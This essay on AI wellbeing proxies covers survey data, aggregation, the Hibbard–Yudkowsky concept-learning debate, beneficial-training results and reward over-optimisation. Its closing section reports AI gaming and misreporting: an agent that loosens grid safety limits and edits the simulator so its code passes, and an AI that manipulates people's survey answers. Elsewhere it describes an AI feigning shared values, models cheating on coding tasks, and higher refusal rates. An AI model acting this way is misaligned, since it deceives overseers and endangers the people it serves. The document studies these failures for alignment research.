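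Nobody knows how far adaptation distorts survey data. Robeyns cites Tania Burchardt's analysis of people born in Britain in 1970, which found that past deprivation strongly influenced whether sixteen-year-olds who could stay in education chose to do so. She also cites David Clark, who found only limited support for the adaptation argument in development studies. Researchers can check whether aspirations differ by class, caste or gender, but Robeyns doubts that they can always remove the effect from a large dataset.

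Adaptation harms a proxy more when more people in the same circumstances have adapted. If one overworked, ill person in a hundred has come to accept their situation, the model learns mainly from the other ninety-nine and scores those circumstances low. If most of them have come to accept it, the model learns that overwork and illness barely reduce wellbeing, and an AI that follows the model will do little to relieve them.

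The grass-counter has the opposite problem. Rawls concluded that counting grass would be this man's good. But most people who spent their days alone counting grass would be miserable, so a realistic model that knew only his circumstances would give him a low score. A hedonist would say the score is wrong, while an objective list theorist could say it is right by accident. Either way, an AI acting on the score would try to get him to stop.

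### What reports are good for

Self-reports are still informative despite these cases. Oparina and colleagues note that wellbeing answers correlate well with objective outcomes and generally predict behaviour better than many other variables in social science. People who report being satisfied also smile more, and their friends rate them as happier. In Finland, low life satisfaction predicted suicide twenty years later.

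This is good evidence that reports track how people feel in ordinary circumstances, but much weaker evidence about people who are deceived or have adapted to bad conditions. The deceived businessman smiles as often as the man with a loving family. Dissatisfied workers tend to quit, but someone who has adapted to a bad job rates it highly and stays, so the rating correctly predicts the behaviour.

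Another response is to ask about more than satisfaction. In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) compiled 136 aspects of wellbeing from philosophy, psychology and economics, then asked about 4,600 Americans to choose between pairs of imaginary options that differed in a few of these aspects. The researchers varied the aspects at random, so they could estimate how much weight respondents gave each one. Respondents gave happiness and life satisfaction high weight, but gave at least as much to family, security, freedom, and morality and meaning. When they voted on policies for the whole country, they also gave high weight to political rights and compassion for the poor.

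Benjamin and colleagues propose combining the aspects into an index, where *w*ₖ is a person's level of aspect *k* and *u* is their overall wellbeing:

Δ*u* ≈ Σₖ (∂*u*/∂*w*ₖ) Δ*w*ₖ

The method multiplies the change in each aspect by its weight and adds up the results. This works for small changes, but a large change may alter the weights, since a person who has lost most of their freedom may value the rest of it more. The method also assumes that hypothetical choices reveal what people truly prefer. Benjamin and colleagues say this assumption is "surely wrong", but they still prefer the method to letting experts pick the weights.

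### Predicting a report and changing it

When Oparina and colleagues gave their models only the usual variables, marital status was among the best predictors of life satisfaction in all three countries they studied. A married person will probably report a higher score than a single one, but marrying wouldn't necessarily raise the single person's score by the difference, because satisfied people may be more likely to marry.

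In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, half are cheerful by temperament and half are gloomy. Marriage there adds 0.3 points to anyone's life satisfaction, and cheerful people are twice as likely to marry as gloomy people.

| Invented town | Married | Their average score | Single | Their average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 400 | 8.3 | 100 | 8.0 |
| Gloomy | 200 | 6.3 | 300 | 6.0 |
| Everyone | 600 | 7.6 | 400 | 6.5 |

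A model given only people's marital status predicts a life satisfaction of 7.6 for married people and 6.5 for single people. These are the best possible predictions from that information. But suppose an AI treats the gap as the effect of marriage and finds a spouse for all 400 single people. The predicted gain is about 450 points in total, but the real gain is 120.

Statisticians write the two quantities differently. E[S | married] is the average score of people who are married. E[S | do(married)] is the average score if someone intervened to make everyone married. The proxy learns the first, and an AI choosing what to do needs the second. Here, the second can be worked out from the first by comparing people of the same temperament and then averaging over the whole town:

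E[S | do(married)] = 0.5 × 8.3 + 0.5 × 6.3 = 7.3

E[S | do(single)] = 0.5 × 8.0 + 0.5 × 6.0 = 7.0

The difference is 0.3, which is the true effect. The calculation assumes that temperament is the only thing that influences both marriage and satisfaction, and that there are married and single people of each temperament. The survey must also have recorded temperament before anyone married, because if a good marriage makes people more cheerful, comparing married and single people who are equally cheerful afterwards hides part of marriage's effect.

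This last assumption is a problem for models with hundreds of variables, like the larger ones Oparina and colleagues trained, because some of the variables are probably consequences of others. If marriage improves satisfaction by improving health, a model that holds health fixed will understate marriage's effect on satisfaction. Adding variables can therefore make a model's predictions more accurate and its estimates of effects less accurate.

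The same caution applies to the curves these models fit. Oparina and colleagues found that predicted satisfaction stopped rising above a household income of about £40,000 in Britain and €50,000 in Germany, but kept rising in the United States. Their methods can find the shape of a relationship without assuming it, but they don't show how much of the difference in satisfaction is caused by income. An AI that treated the British curve as the effect of income would see no benefit in raising any household's income above about £40,000.

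A randomised experiment avoids most of these assumptions. If a coin toss decides who gets something, the two groups will be alike on average in temperament and everything else, including things nobody measured. Researchers can't randomly assign marriage, but they can randomly offer people couples counselling, cash or a place on a retraining scheme. When an experiment is impossible, they can follow the same people for years and compare each person's answers before and after a change. This removes the influence of a fixed temperament, but not of other changes, such as a new job that both cheered someone up and helped them find a partner.

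Even a good experiment shows only the effect of a particular programme on the people who took part. In the invented town, marriage helps everyone equally, but real single people may have had good reasons for staying single. Marriages arranged by an AI could help them by less than 0.3 points, or make them miserable.

### What a point is worth

Even if the AI knew how each policy would affect everyone's answers, it would still have to add up the effects, which means treating a rise from 3 to 4 as worth the same as a rise from 8 to 9. The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang object that wellbeing scales are ordinal, meaning that the answers rank people but don't measure how far apart they are.

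If everyone in one town answers 7, while in another half the people answer 4 and half answer 9, the averages are 7 and 6.5, so the first town looks better off. But if each step above 7 represents twice as much wellbeing as each step below it, a 9 counts as 11, the second town's average becomes 7.5, and the second town ranks higher. The answers can't show which scale is right, because both scales put people in the same order.

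Bond and Lang showed that the problem is very general. Suppose that wellbeing in each of two groups follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Stretching the top of the scale by replacing each score *x* with e^(*cx*) turns a group's average into

e^(*c*μ + *c*²σ²/2)

With a large enough *c*, the group with the wider spread ranks higher, however low its mean. Stretching the bottom of the scale instead favours the group with the narrower spread. So unless the spreads are equal, some version of the scale reverses the ranking.

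One reply is that many of these reversals need a very strange scale. Take two groups with standard deviations of 1 and 2 points. If the first group's mean is 0.2 points higher, the formula reverses the ranking once the step from 9 to 10 is worth about three times the step from 0 to 1, a ratio that is hard to rule out. If its mean is a full point higher, the top step would have to be worth about 400 times the bottom one. Rankings based on large differences between groups are therefore fairly safe from reversal, but the policies an AI would compare may differ by only a few tenths of a point per person.

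Other economists defend equal steps directly. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, list three of their arguments. A numbered scale encourages people to space their answers evenly, models' errors are about the same size across the scale, and people can guess each other's scores reasonably well. Cooper and colleagues reply that this is evidence about how people use the numbers. Someone can space their answers evenly and still care far more about getting from 2 to 3 than from 8 to 9.

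### Sums and unequal lives

Adding up scores also requires a view about fairness. In the London Review of Books' *On Ethics and Economics*, the philosopher John Broome doubts that anyone can first measure two people's gains and losses and then decide how much each should count. He thinks comparing the good of different people is itself a value judgement as well as a factual matter.

Many of the options fit one formula, in which *s*ᵢ is person *i*'s score and *g* converts scores into social value:

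W = Σᵢ *g*(*s*ᵢ)

If *g* is a straight line, only the total matters, as in the WELLBY. If *g* rises steeply at first and then flattens, a point counts for more when it goes to someone who is badly off. The extreme case is a rule inspired by Rawls that counts only the wellbeing of the worst-off person. The choice of *g* can change decisions. The AI in the earlier example preferred retraining, at 6,000 points, to parks, at 5,000. If the retrained workers were already at 8, the park users were at 5, and a point at 5 counted 1.5 times as much as a point at 8, the AI would prefer parks.

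Cooper and colleagues asked 300 people in Britain to rate descriptions of five imaginary lives, from someone with a perfect job and a loving family to someone ill, isolated and struggling to pay the bills. The median ratings were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. Participants then chose between a middling life for certain and a gamble on a better or worse one. In a second set of choices, they acted as policymakers and could either give everyone the same life or accept a policy that made some people better off and others worse off, without knowing which group they would be in themselves. The chance of the worse outcome started at 1 in 2 and fell in steps, to as low as 1 in a million, until the participant accepted the gamble.

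If a person is indifferent when the chance of the worse outcome is *p*, then

U(middle) = *p* × U(worse) + (1 − *p*) × U(better)

and the loss matters (1 − *p*)/*p* times as much to them as the gain. In gambles that didn't involve death, the median participant weighted losses 2.2 times as heavily as gains when choosing for themselves. They refused even odds but accepted a 1-in-5 chance of the worse life. When choosing for society, they refused 1 in 5 and accepted 1 in 10, which gives a ratio of about 6.

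Overall, 87% of participants were averse to inequality and 79% to personal risk, and neither was correlated with political views. Almost three quarters were more averse to inequality than to personal risk. This is a little puzzling, because someone who doesn't know their place in society faces the same gamble in both cases. Participants may be more careful with other people's lives than with their own.

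Average life satisfaction in the UK was 7.45 in 2023. Based on the choices about society, Cooper and colleagues calculate that this unequal distribution is only as good as everyone scoring 6.5, or 5.7 using the median participant's preferences. These figures are fragile, partly because people tend to overestimate tiny probabilities. After a typical correction for this, the equivalent score is only 0.3 to 0.7 points below the average, depending on the method.

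Most participants in the experiment would reject a simple sum, which is a good reason not to treat it as neutral. The experiment doesn't show what should replace it, because the same choices could mean that a step up the scale is worth less near the top, or that people give priority to the worst off even if every step is worth the same. Cooper and colleagues also think that human rights hold whatever the result of the calculation. They recommend that no system that needs such figures should operate without human supervision, "certainly not at the present time, and perhaps never".

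### Whose wellbeing counts

Any total also depends on whose wellbeing it includes. Household surveys of adults leave out children, and usually people in prisons and care homes. A developer would have to estimate their scores from other people's answers. Animals can't answer surveys, so a proxy trained on human life satisfaction counts their suffering only if it makes some human less satisfied.

Future people are even harder to account for, because an AI's choices could affect how many of them there are. A future with 10 billion people who would each rate their lives 7 has a total score of 70 billion, while one with 100 billion people at 2.4 has a total of 240 billion. Derek Parfit called this kind of result the repugnant conclusion, in which a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living counts as better than a smaller one whose lives are very good.

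The answer depends partly on which score counts as zero. If a life at 2 is no better than not existing, each person should count only for the points above 2, and the smaller population has the higher total, 50 billion to 40 billion. Nobody has established this level. Cooper and colleagues cite an earlier study in which participants treated death as equivalent to about 2 out of 10, but their own participants were very reluctant to risk death even when starting from a life at that level.

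Maximising average wellbeing avoids the repugnant conclusion, but it counts the birth of a happy person as a loss if that person would be even slightly less happy than average. If an AI instead counted only the people who will exist whatever it does, it would leave out almost everyone after a few generations, because large policies change who meets whom and when they have children.

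## Whether a classifier learns the concept its makers meant

Future people may also live in circumstances that no rater or survey respondent has seen. A proxy will score those lives anyway, and whether the scores make sense depends on what the model learned from its training examples. Two AI theorists argued about this in the 2000s, before anyone had trained proxies like the ones above, and alignment researchers still disagree about who was right.

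### Hibbard's happiness recogniser

Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, proposed building a benevolent AI in two stages. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build the trained recogniser into far more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness would reinforce whatever those machines were doing. The recogniser is a learned wellbeing proxy that serves as the training reward and, if the plan works, as the AI's final objective.

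Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, objected that an AI could satisfy the recogniser with a euphoria drug, or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins", in a message quoted in Hibbard's email of May 2003. He said the scheme would seem to work while the AI was too weak to replace people with mannequins. In a later draft he asked whether the galaxy would end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) answered that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than a human, and that such pictures would certainly not fool it.

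Yudkowsky rebutted that answer in his 2008 essay *Magical Categories*. His argument is about learning from examples in general, so it applies to any wellbeing proxy, including one trained on survey answers or ranked scenarios.

### Why examples leave the concept open

There are 2³ = 8 possible images made of three pixels, each black or white. If a concept is any rule that sorts all eight into "smile" and "not a smile", there are 2⁸ = 256 possible concepts. If a developer labels five of the images, 2³ = 8 rules still fit every label. For each of the three unlabelled images, four of these rules count it as a smile and four don't, so the labels alone give no information about how to classify it.

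Larger images make this worse. Yudkowsky's example is a black-and-white picture of 256 by 256 pixels, which has 2^65,536 possible versions. Nobody could label more than a tiny fraction of them.

Learning works in practice because every learner has an inductive bias, meaning that it favours some rules over others before it receives any labels. A learner that favours simple rules will avoid most of the bizarre ones that fit the data, but the simplest rule that fits isn't always the one the developer had in mind.

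Yudkowsky illustrates how a classifier can learn the wrong concept with a story that he could never trace to a source and that may be untrue. In the story, US Army researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest. It then sorted another 100 photographs perfectly, but in the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. The other 100 photographs came from the same days, so testing on them didn't expose the mistake.

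His main example uses two small datasets. In the first, a developer labels three smiles as positive and some frowns, two cats, a boat and a car as negative. The AI later becomes superintelligent and meets a second, unlabelled set, which contains another smile, more frowns and cats, and some things it has never seen before. At least two rules fit everything the developer labelled:

| | Developer's label | Intended rule | Another rule that fits |
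|---|---|---|---|
| Human smiles | Smile | Smile | Smile |
| Frowns, cats, a boat, a car | Not a smile | Not a smile | Not a smile |
| Galaxies, nanofactories | None | Not a smile | Not a smile |
| Molecular smiley faces | None | Not a smile | Smile |

More photographs of smiling people and cats wouldn't separate the two rules, and neither would a bigger network, because both rules already classify such photographs perfectly.

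Yudkowsky thinks a molecular smiley face seems obviously not to be a smile only because people know what they want the category for. The same people would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling if they were asked to sort paintings, although she is only paint. Hibbard excludes the molecular faces because he doesn't want an AI to make them, and that judgement draws on everything he values. Those values didn't affect how he would label ordinary photographs, so a learner can't infer them from the labels. Nor can it infer moral considerations that arise only once a new technology exists.

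The counting argument applies to every learner, so some of Hibbard's objections do not answer it. Hibbard complained that Yudkowsky relied on primitive neural networks and had shown no general problem, and his *Reply to AIRisk* points out that reinforcement learning is a framework, not a particular algorithm. Both points are fair about the tank story, but a better algorithm is still a learner with a bias. Hibbard has a stronger case on the argument's limits, because it shows that a classifier could go wrong on new cases but not how often a good one would, or whether its errors would resemble molecular smiley faces.

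By 2006, Hibbard had moved on from hard-wired recognition and asked critics to address a paper he published in 2004. In Yudkowsky's description of the revision, people's expressions of agreement would keep correcting the AI's definition of happiness, and happiness would reinforce its other behaviour. This is an improvement, because a person could correct the AI about the first molecular smiley face before it made any more. But the AI also has to learn from examples what counts as agreement. Yudkowsky expected it to mass-produce whatever its classifier counted as a programmer saying "Yes, that's happiness!", perhaps about hydrogen atoms, which are easy to make.

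He also had a separate objection, which would apply even to a perfectly accurate classifier. An AI that had learned exactly what Hibbard meant by a smile could still wire people's faces into permanent smiles. The mistake would then lie in using smiles to stand for happiness.

### What modern learning changes

The counting argument applies to language models as much as to any network from 2001, but the bias has changed. A language model learns to predict an enormous amount of human writing before developers train it on labels or rewards. By then it has many human concepts, so the later training mostly has to pick one out. The experiment by Freire and colleagues is consistent with this, since a rough scale of pleasantness was already present in embeddings from ordinary language models.

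*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) looked for finer distinctions in three small open models that had no assistant training. It used linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Each probe finds a direction in that activity that separates, for example, sentences about harm from matched neutral ones. The six probes covered care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. If a model had only a general sense that a sentence was about morality, all six directions would coincide and their average cosine similarity would be 1, whereas directions with nothing in common would average about 0. The average was 0.26, against 0.013 for a comparable set of non-moral concepts, so the models separated the six kinds of moral content but also represented something they share.

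This pattern appeared early in training, well before the probes reached their full accuracy. The theory of human moral psychology behind the six categories puts care, fairness and liberty in one group and the other three in another, but the probes showed no sign of that grouping. The test was too small to rule the grouping out, though the most consistent pairing, care with sanctity, linked categories from different groups. Reblitz-Richardson thinks the structure reflects statistical patterns in the training text.

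The claim that the intended boundary isn't in the data has also weakened. It was true of photographs of smiles, but human writing is full of arguments about strange cases, including science fiction about drugged utopias and essays about molecular smiley faces. A chatbot can draw on these and easily answer that a tiny picture of a face is not a happy person. The claim still holds for situations nobody has written about.

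Yudkowsky's comparison with chess has held up less well. He ridiculed the idea that training a neural network on winning and losing sequences of moves would produce a chess player. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength with a network trained on games it played against itself. His defenders reply that AlphaZero also searched ahead through possible moves, so it was never just a classifier. A more important difference for wellbeing is that AlphaZero could get a correct label for any new kind of position by playing the game out, because the rules of chess determine who won. There is no equivalent way to check a wellbeing proxy's score for a new kind of life.

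### Learned faces and learned values

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that the values an AI learns might be close enough to human ones. Yudkowsky had claimed that human value is fragile, meaning that leaving out a single component could ruin the future. An AI without a dislike of boredom, for example, might repeat one perfect moment for ever. Grace answers that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong, yet image generators hardly ever leave out the nose. She suggests that leaving out boredom is a mistake people make when they write down human values from memory, as a child drawing a face from memory leaves out the nose, and that a model trained on a lot of data makes smaller errors of other kinds. Her evidence is a website of computer-generated faces, where she once saw a face made of neon green goo but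 almost all the faces look normal.

She adds that people's values differ from one another, and that people learn many of them from examples. An AI whose values fell within the human range might therefore be no worse than a future run by other people. She admits that an AI's values could differ from ours by more than this, because training data is finite and because training might produce an AI that only pretends to share the values it was taught, having worked out that pretending is to its advantage.

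Critics of the analogy responded that a model asked for the most face-like image possible produces one that doesn't look very human. Others pointed out that image generators produce typical faces rather than the most face-like ones, and that a generator set to the middle of its range produces an ordinary face.

The central issue in this exchange was the difference between models that generate examples and models that score them. A generator produces examples that resemble its training data, and it succeeds if nearly all of them look right. A wellbeing proxy is a scorer, and an AI that searches for the highest score may find exactly the cases the scorer gets wrong. Grace's faces are good evidence that learning captures the main features of a complicated concept, but poor evidence that a scorer stays accurate when an AI searches hard for high scores.

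An AI could also plan more like a generator, by sampling plans that resemble ones people already consider good. The critics accept that staying near familiar examples makes errors less likely, but object that many good futures would look strange today and that an AI that avoided everything strange would never reach them.

### Knowing a concept and acting on it

A con artist may understand what would hurt a victim and not care. An AI could likewise give excellent answers about human wellbeing while choosing its actions by some other standard. Classifier accuracy and internal probes test a model's knowledge, but not whether it uses that knowledge to decide what to do.

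This distinction is central to a dispute over whether language models have refuted the older argument. In 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication", by which he meant conveying the boundaries of categories like "good". On a plain reading, he believed labelled examples couldn't teach an AI what people value. Critics say language models have since learned this far better than he thought possible, and long before becoming dangerous. His defenders say the hard part was always making an AI care about those values, and that everyone expected a superintelligence to understand people eventually.

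The critics are right that the 2008 essay is mostly about communication, but the defenders have a better argument than the one about what everyone expected. Developers can shape an AI's goals only while it is still weak enough to correct. If the AI came to understand wellbeing properly only after that, it would be too late to build its goals on that understanding. Much therefore depends on whether today's models already understand wellbeing well enough for developers to use that understanding as a goal, or only well enough for ordinary cases.

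Joe Carlsmith, reviewing more recent arguments by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, thinks that understanding a concept early makes an AI more likely to be motivated by it but doesn't guarantee this. Yudkowsky and Soares often compare AI training with evolution, which selected people for spreading their genes, yet people use contraception. Carlsmith points out that evolution couldn't aim human motives directly at genetic fitness, because people had no concept of it until recently. A language model has concepts like honesty and helpfulness before developers start rewarding anything, so those concepts are more likely to shape its motives.

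### Giving "human flourishing" a value directly

Some alignment researchers have considered a more direct way to turn an AI's knowledge into motivation. It assumes an AI organised a little like a brain, in which one part forms thoughts about the world and another, the value function, rates how appealing each thought is. People can pick up new values quite suddenly. For example, a teenager whose idol raves about the moon may start collecting moon posters and feel horror at the idea of anyone blowing the moon up.

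Developers would let the AI learn from text and video until it had a concept of human flourishing. They would then look for the internal activity that goes with the concept, perhaps by checking which artificial neurons respond when someone in a video says the words. Finally, they would edit the value function so that this activity rated very highly and everything else rated zero. If the appeal of a plan is roughly a weighted sum over the concepts it involves, then

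V(plan) ≈ Σᵢ *a*ᵢ*v*ᵢ

where *a*ᵢ is how strongly the plan involves concept *i*, and *v*ᵢ is the value attached to that concept. With only one large *v*ᵢ, the AI would favour plans that strongly involve flourishing. Recharging its battery would have no appeal in itself, but recharging in order to help people later would.

An AI that values human flourishing would reject a plan to persuade itself that everyone was already flourishing. It would judge the plan by the values it had at the time, and the plan would change only its own beliefs.

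Other difficulties are harder to dismiss. The neurons might represent a person saying "human flourishing" in a video rather than flourishing itself, so developers would need good tools to check what the neurons represent. They would also have to make the edit after the AI understood the concept but before it could resist. An AI with limited time to think has to place some value on useful habits, which could then compete with flourishing. The plan's proponents don't know whether it would lead to a good future.

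### An AI without human reactions

A later worry about the plan is that the concept might not extend to new situations as people expect. Suppose a new implant lets couples feel everything their partner feels. It brings them closer and makes them happier but takes away most of their privacy and independence. People who wonder whether these couples are flourishing will imagine the life from several angles and notice their own reactions to it. To call a life flourishing is partly to say that it seems good, so people rely largely on these reactions to decide whether the word applies to a new case.

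An AI built to the plan above would have learned its associations with "human flourishing" from its training material. Some of these suggest that the linked couples are flourishing, and others suggest that they aren't. With nothing like human reactions to consult, the AI might decide more or less at random. It might reject every unfamiliar way of life, or form a new concept for the couples and attach no value to it. If developers let feedback keep adjusting its values, the AI might learn to exploit mistakes in the feedback. Freezing its values would avoid that problem but leave it with concepts formed before the implant existed.

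Several people who replied to this argument thought it underrated existing models. Systems such as Claude Opus already reason in detail about unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions from human writing and later training. One reply added that innate reactions can't be the whole source of human morality, since for most of history people lived alongside slavery without objecting. Concern for distant strangers spread largely through argument and culture, and a model can learn both from text. Another commenter guessed that, after thinking about a moral question for a day, the argument's author would agree more closely with Claude 4 Opus than with most people who had spent the same time on it.

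The response was that current models behave well mainly because they imitate people, and that this may not last. Developers are using more reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever works, and future systems may learn less from human writing. Another part of the response was that science-fiction cases are a weak test, because models have been trained on text about them.

The people who replied seem to be right about current models, which apply human concepts to odd cases better than one would expect from the argument. Whether future models will do so depends largely on how developers train them.

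### How human-like an AI's motives need to be

Carlsmith is optimistic about concepts, but he still accepts parts of the older argument. He expects the motives of AIs built with current methods to be somewhat alien. He also grants, for the sake of argument, that if an AI pursues long-term outcomes with enormous power, even slightly wrong values could produce a future that is worthless to people. He argues that developers should instead build an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power.

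Such an AI needs the right attitude to its own actions more than it needs an exact picture of a good future. An AI that refuses to lie checks whether its own action would be a lie, and doesn't try to minimise the amount of lying in the world. It can have a rather odd concept of lying and still be safe, provided that it refuses in the situations it meets. Carlsmith compares it to an image classifier, which can be reliable enough to use even though some altered pictures would fool it but not a person.

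This is a problem for using a wellbeing score as an AI's final objective, because an AI that maximised the score far into the future is the kind that Carlsmith thinks must have the right values. A filter that blocks harmful suggestions can make more mistakes and still work, because it only has to recognise the harms that come up.

Tolerance for error has limits, because an AI given a difficult long-term task and told not to lie may find some other unacceptable way to complete it. Alien motives also make it harder to predict how an AI will behave the first time it could do serious damage. Carlsmith thinks relying on smarter-than-human AIs with strange motives to refuse power might work but would be extremely dangerous.

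### Training on good behaviour

Earlier studies found that models trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, could start behaving badly in unrelated situations. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports an OpenAI experiment that tested whether good behaviour would spread in the same way.

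They chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness, caution about serious risks and openness to correction. A language model wrote realistic conversations that tested these traits in twelve fields, such as health, law and engineering, along with criteria for grading the replies. In one training run, these conversations made up 5% of the data and OpenAI's usual reinforcement learning tasks made up the rest. A baseline model started from the same point and trained with the same amount of computing power, but only on the usual tasks.

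In one test, a user said they were home alone that week while stopping a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative, and asked for calming films. The baseline model recommended some films. The trained model warned that stopping suddenly can cause seizures and urged the user to speak to a doctor or pharmacist before it suggested any films.

The trained model did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 evaluations that other people had designed or that OpenAI already used. The average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The model improved significantly on 30 evaluations and declined significantly on three, in the statistical sense.

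A narrower run, in which the 5% was all health conversations, bears more directly on Yudkowsky's argument. That training was equally consistent with at least two lessons, being honest and careful about health and being honest and careful in general. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the models on 19 evaluations, and the health-trained model did better on 17. It cheated less on coding tasks that couldn't be completed honestly, with its score rising from 0.14 to 0.40, and it was less deceptive in its written reasoning. On a general test of misalignment, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Overall, the model mostly behaved as if it had learned the broader lesson.

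The reward seems to have caused the improvements. The original reward improved results on seven of ten representative evaluations. When the researchers kept the mixed set of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, none of the ten improved significantly.

Some of the gain could have come from refusing more often. The main trained model refused 23.9% of the time on alignment evaluations and 2.7% of the time in everyday conversations, compared with 13.2% and 1.5% for the baseline. But it did better on 19 of 20 evaluations even when the researchers compared only cases that neither model refused. The model may also have learned to recognise artificial tests and behave well in them, but this can't easily explain the whole gain, because it also did better on 14 of 16 evaluations drawn from real use, though by a smaller average of 3.6 points.

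The good behaviour was also harder to undo. When a prompt told the models to give bad medical advice, the baseline's average score on health evaluations fell from 0.40 to 0.14, while the score of the model with beneficial training fell from 0.46 to 0.34. When the researchers instead trained models to give bad medical advice, the model with beneficial training lost 0.07 points on a set of general alignment questions, and a comparison model lost 0.46. The comparison model had been through no reinforcement learning, so any long course of such training might have had a similar protective effect.

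Jagadeesh and colleagues say that the traits are a starting point for research and don't settle which values an AI should have. The training data and the evaluations also overlap more than their subjects suggest, because honesty helps with both a medical question and a coding task. The results concern behaviour, and an AI with different motives might behave the same way. Every evaluation also needed a way to grade the replies, which is hard to provide for a case like the linked couples, because people would first have to work out what they think about it.

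## What happens when a capable system optimises the score

Even a proxy that has learned the right concept makes mistakes, and an AI that looks for the action with the highest score is especially likely to act on them. An option can score highest because it is very good or because the proxy overrates it, and a wider search finds more overrated options. If the search goes far enough, the score may stop tracking wellbeing, or keep rising while wellbeing falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

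### The best of a thousand options

The best survey models have an R-squared of about 0.30, so their predictions correlate with people's answers at √0.30, or about 0.55. If an AI uses a proxy this accurate to score 1,000 options, and the scores follow a bell curve, the highest-scoring option will score about 3.2 standard deviations above average. Its expected true value, meaning the answers people would actually give, is 0.55 × 3.2, or about 1.8 standard deviations above average.

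That is a good result. A perfect proxy would have gained 3.2, so one that accounts for less than a third of the variation still delivers more than half of the possible gain. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula for a score that equals the true value X plus independent noise Z, where both follow bell curves:

E[X | score = *s*] = E[X] + (*s* − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

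The fraction at the end is 0.30 here. If X has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the noise averages 0, the winner scores about 5.9, of which 1.8 is true value and 4.1 is noise. An AI that treated the score as the true value would expect more than three times the gain it gets. But on these assumptions the expected true value still rises with the score, so extra search does no harm, although it gains less than the score indicates.

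The assumptions are demanding. Britain's average life satisfaction is about 7.45, with a standard deviation of 2 points, so a gain of 1.8 standard deviations would put the selected option at 11 on a scale that stops at 10. The bell curve stops being accurate before that point. An R-squared of 0.30 also describes differences between people in a survey, whereas the AI is choosing between actions, some of which nobody has ever tried. The target is also what people report, which can differ from their actual wellbeing. If reports correlated with wellbeing at 0.7, and the two sets of errors were unrelated, the expected gain in wellbeing would be about 1.2 standard deviations.

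How the errors are distributed matters even more. Human height has a light-tailed distribution, with extreme values so rare that nobody is ten times as tall as average, whereas wealth has a heavy-tailed one, in which one person can own more than thousands of others combined. Suppose the proxy works as before on 999 options in 1,000, but the remaining one triggers a fault that adds at least 100 standard deviations to its score, with no upper limit. Suppose also that the options that trigger the fault are otherwise average.

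| Options searched | Typical top score without faults, in standard deviations | Expected true gain without faults | Expected true gain with rare faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 2.7 | About 0 |

With 1,000 options, there is a 63% chance that at least one triggers the fault, and that option then wins. With a million, a faulty option is virtually certain to win.

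In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a similar result for language models trained on a learned reward. Developers often restrain this training by penalising KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's behaviour has moved from where it started. If the reward's errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty lets the trained model become arbitrarily useful. If they are heavy-tailed, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward despite the penalty while being no more useful than it was before training. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked light-tailed, but they warn that future rewards may not be, since heavy tails are common in real-world data. A wellbeing total could plausibly be heavy-tailed, because an error in one person's score can be multiplied by billions of people and many years.

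### Lucky errors, fooled models and altered answers

Selecting the highest score is enough for chance errors to cause harm, even if nobody exploits them. For the same reason, an employer who hires the most impressive of 1,000 interviewees will usually be a little disappointed. The standard remedy is to discount high scores towards the average, as the formula does. This works only if the AI correctly estimates how large the errors are, and a wide search will tend to find cases where its estimate is wrong.

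A search can also construct inputs that the model gets wrong. Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a neural network to tell apart points on two spheres, one inside the other, with radii of 1 and 1.3. After a million examples, it made no mistakes on 10 million random test points. But the boundary it had learned was a slightly squashed sphere that cut through both surfaces in places, so it misclassified some points on the same spheres its training data came from. Random testing almost never finds these points, but a search aimed at them can. For a wellbeing proxy, the equivalent would be a description of a life, or a plan, whose wording or details raise the score without indicating greater wellbeing.

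Developers can add such examples to the training data with correct labels, a method called adversarial training. In image recognition, they can assume that a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after someone changes a few pixels. No similar rule gives the right label for a strange new way of life. Adversarial training also requires developers to define what an attacker may do, which is hard when the attacker is an AI that can change the world. Larger image models make mistakes that look more human: one very large model relied on shape rather than texture 87% of the time, compared with 96% for people. But people can be fooled too, so a proxy that shared all our mistakes would still have weak points.

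The third kind of failure can occur without any mistake by the model. If the score depends on surveys that people will answer later, an AI can raise it by changing their answers without improving their lives. It could make people afraid to give low marks, interview them just after good news, or discourage unhappy people from taking part. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a similar failure in engineering. A coding agent manages an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing safety simulations. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes. The recorded numbers improve while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

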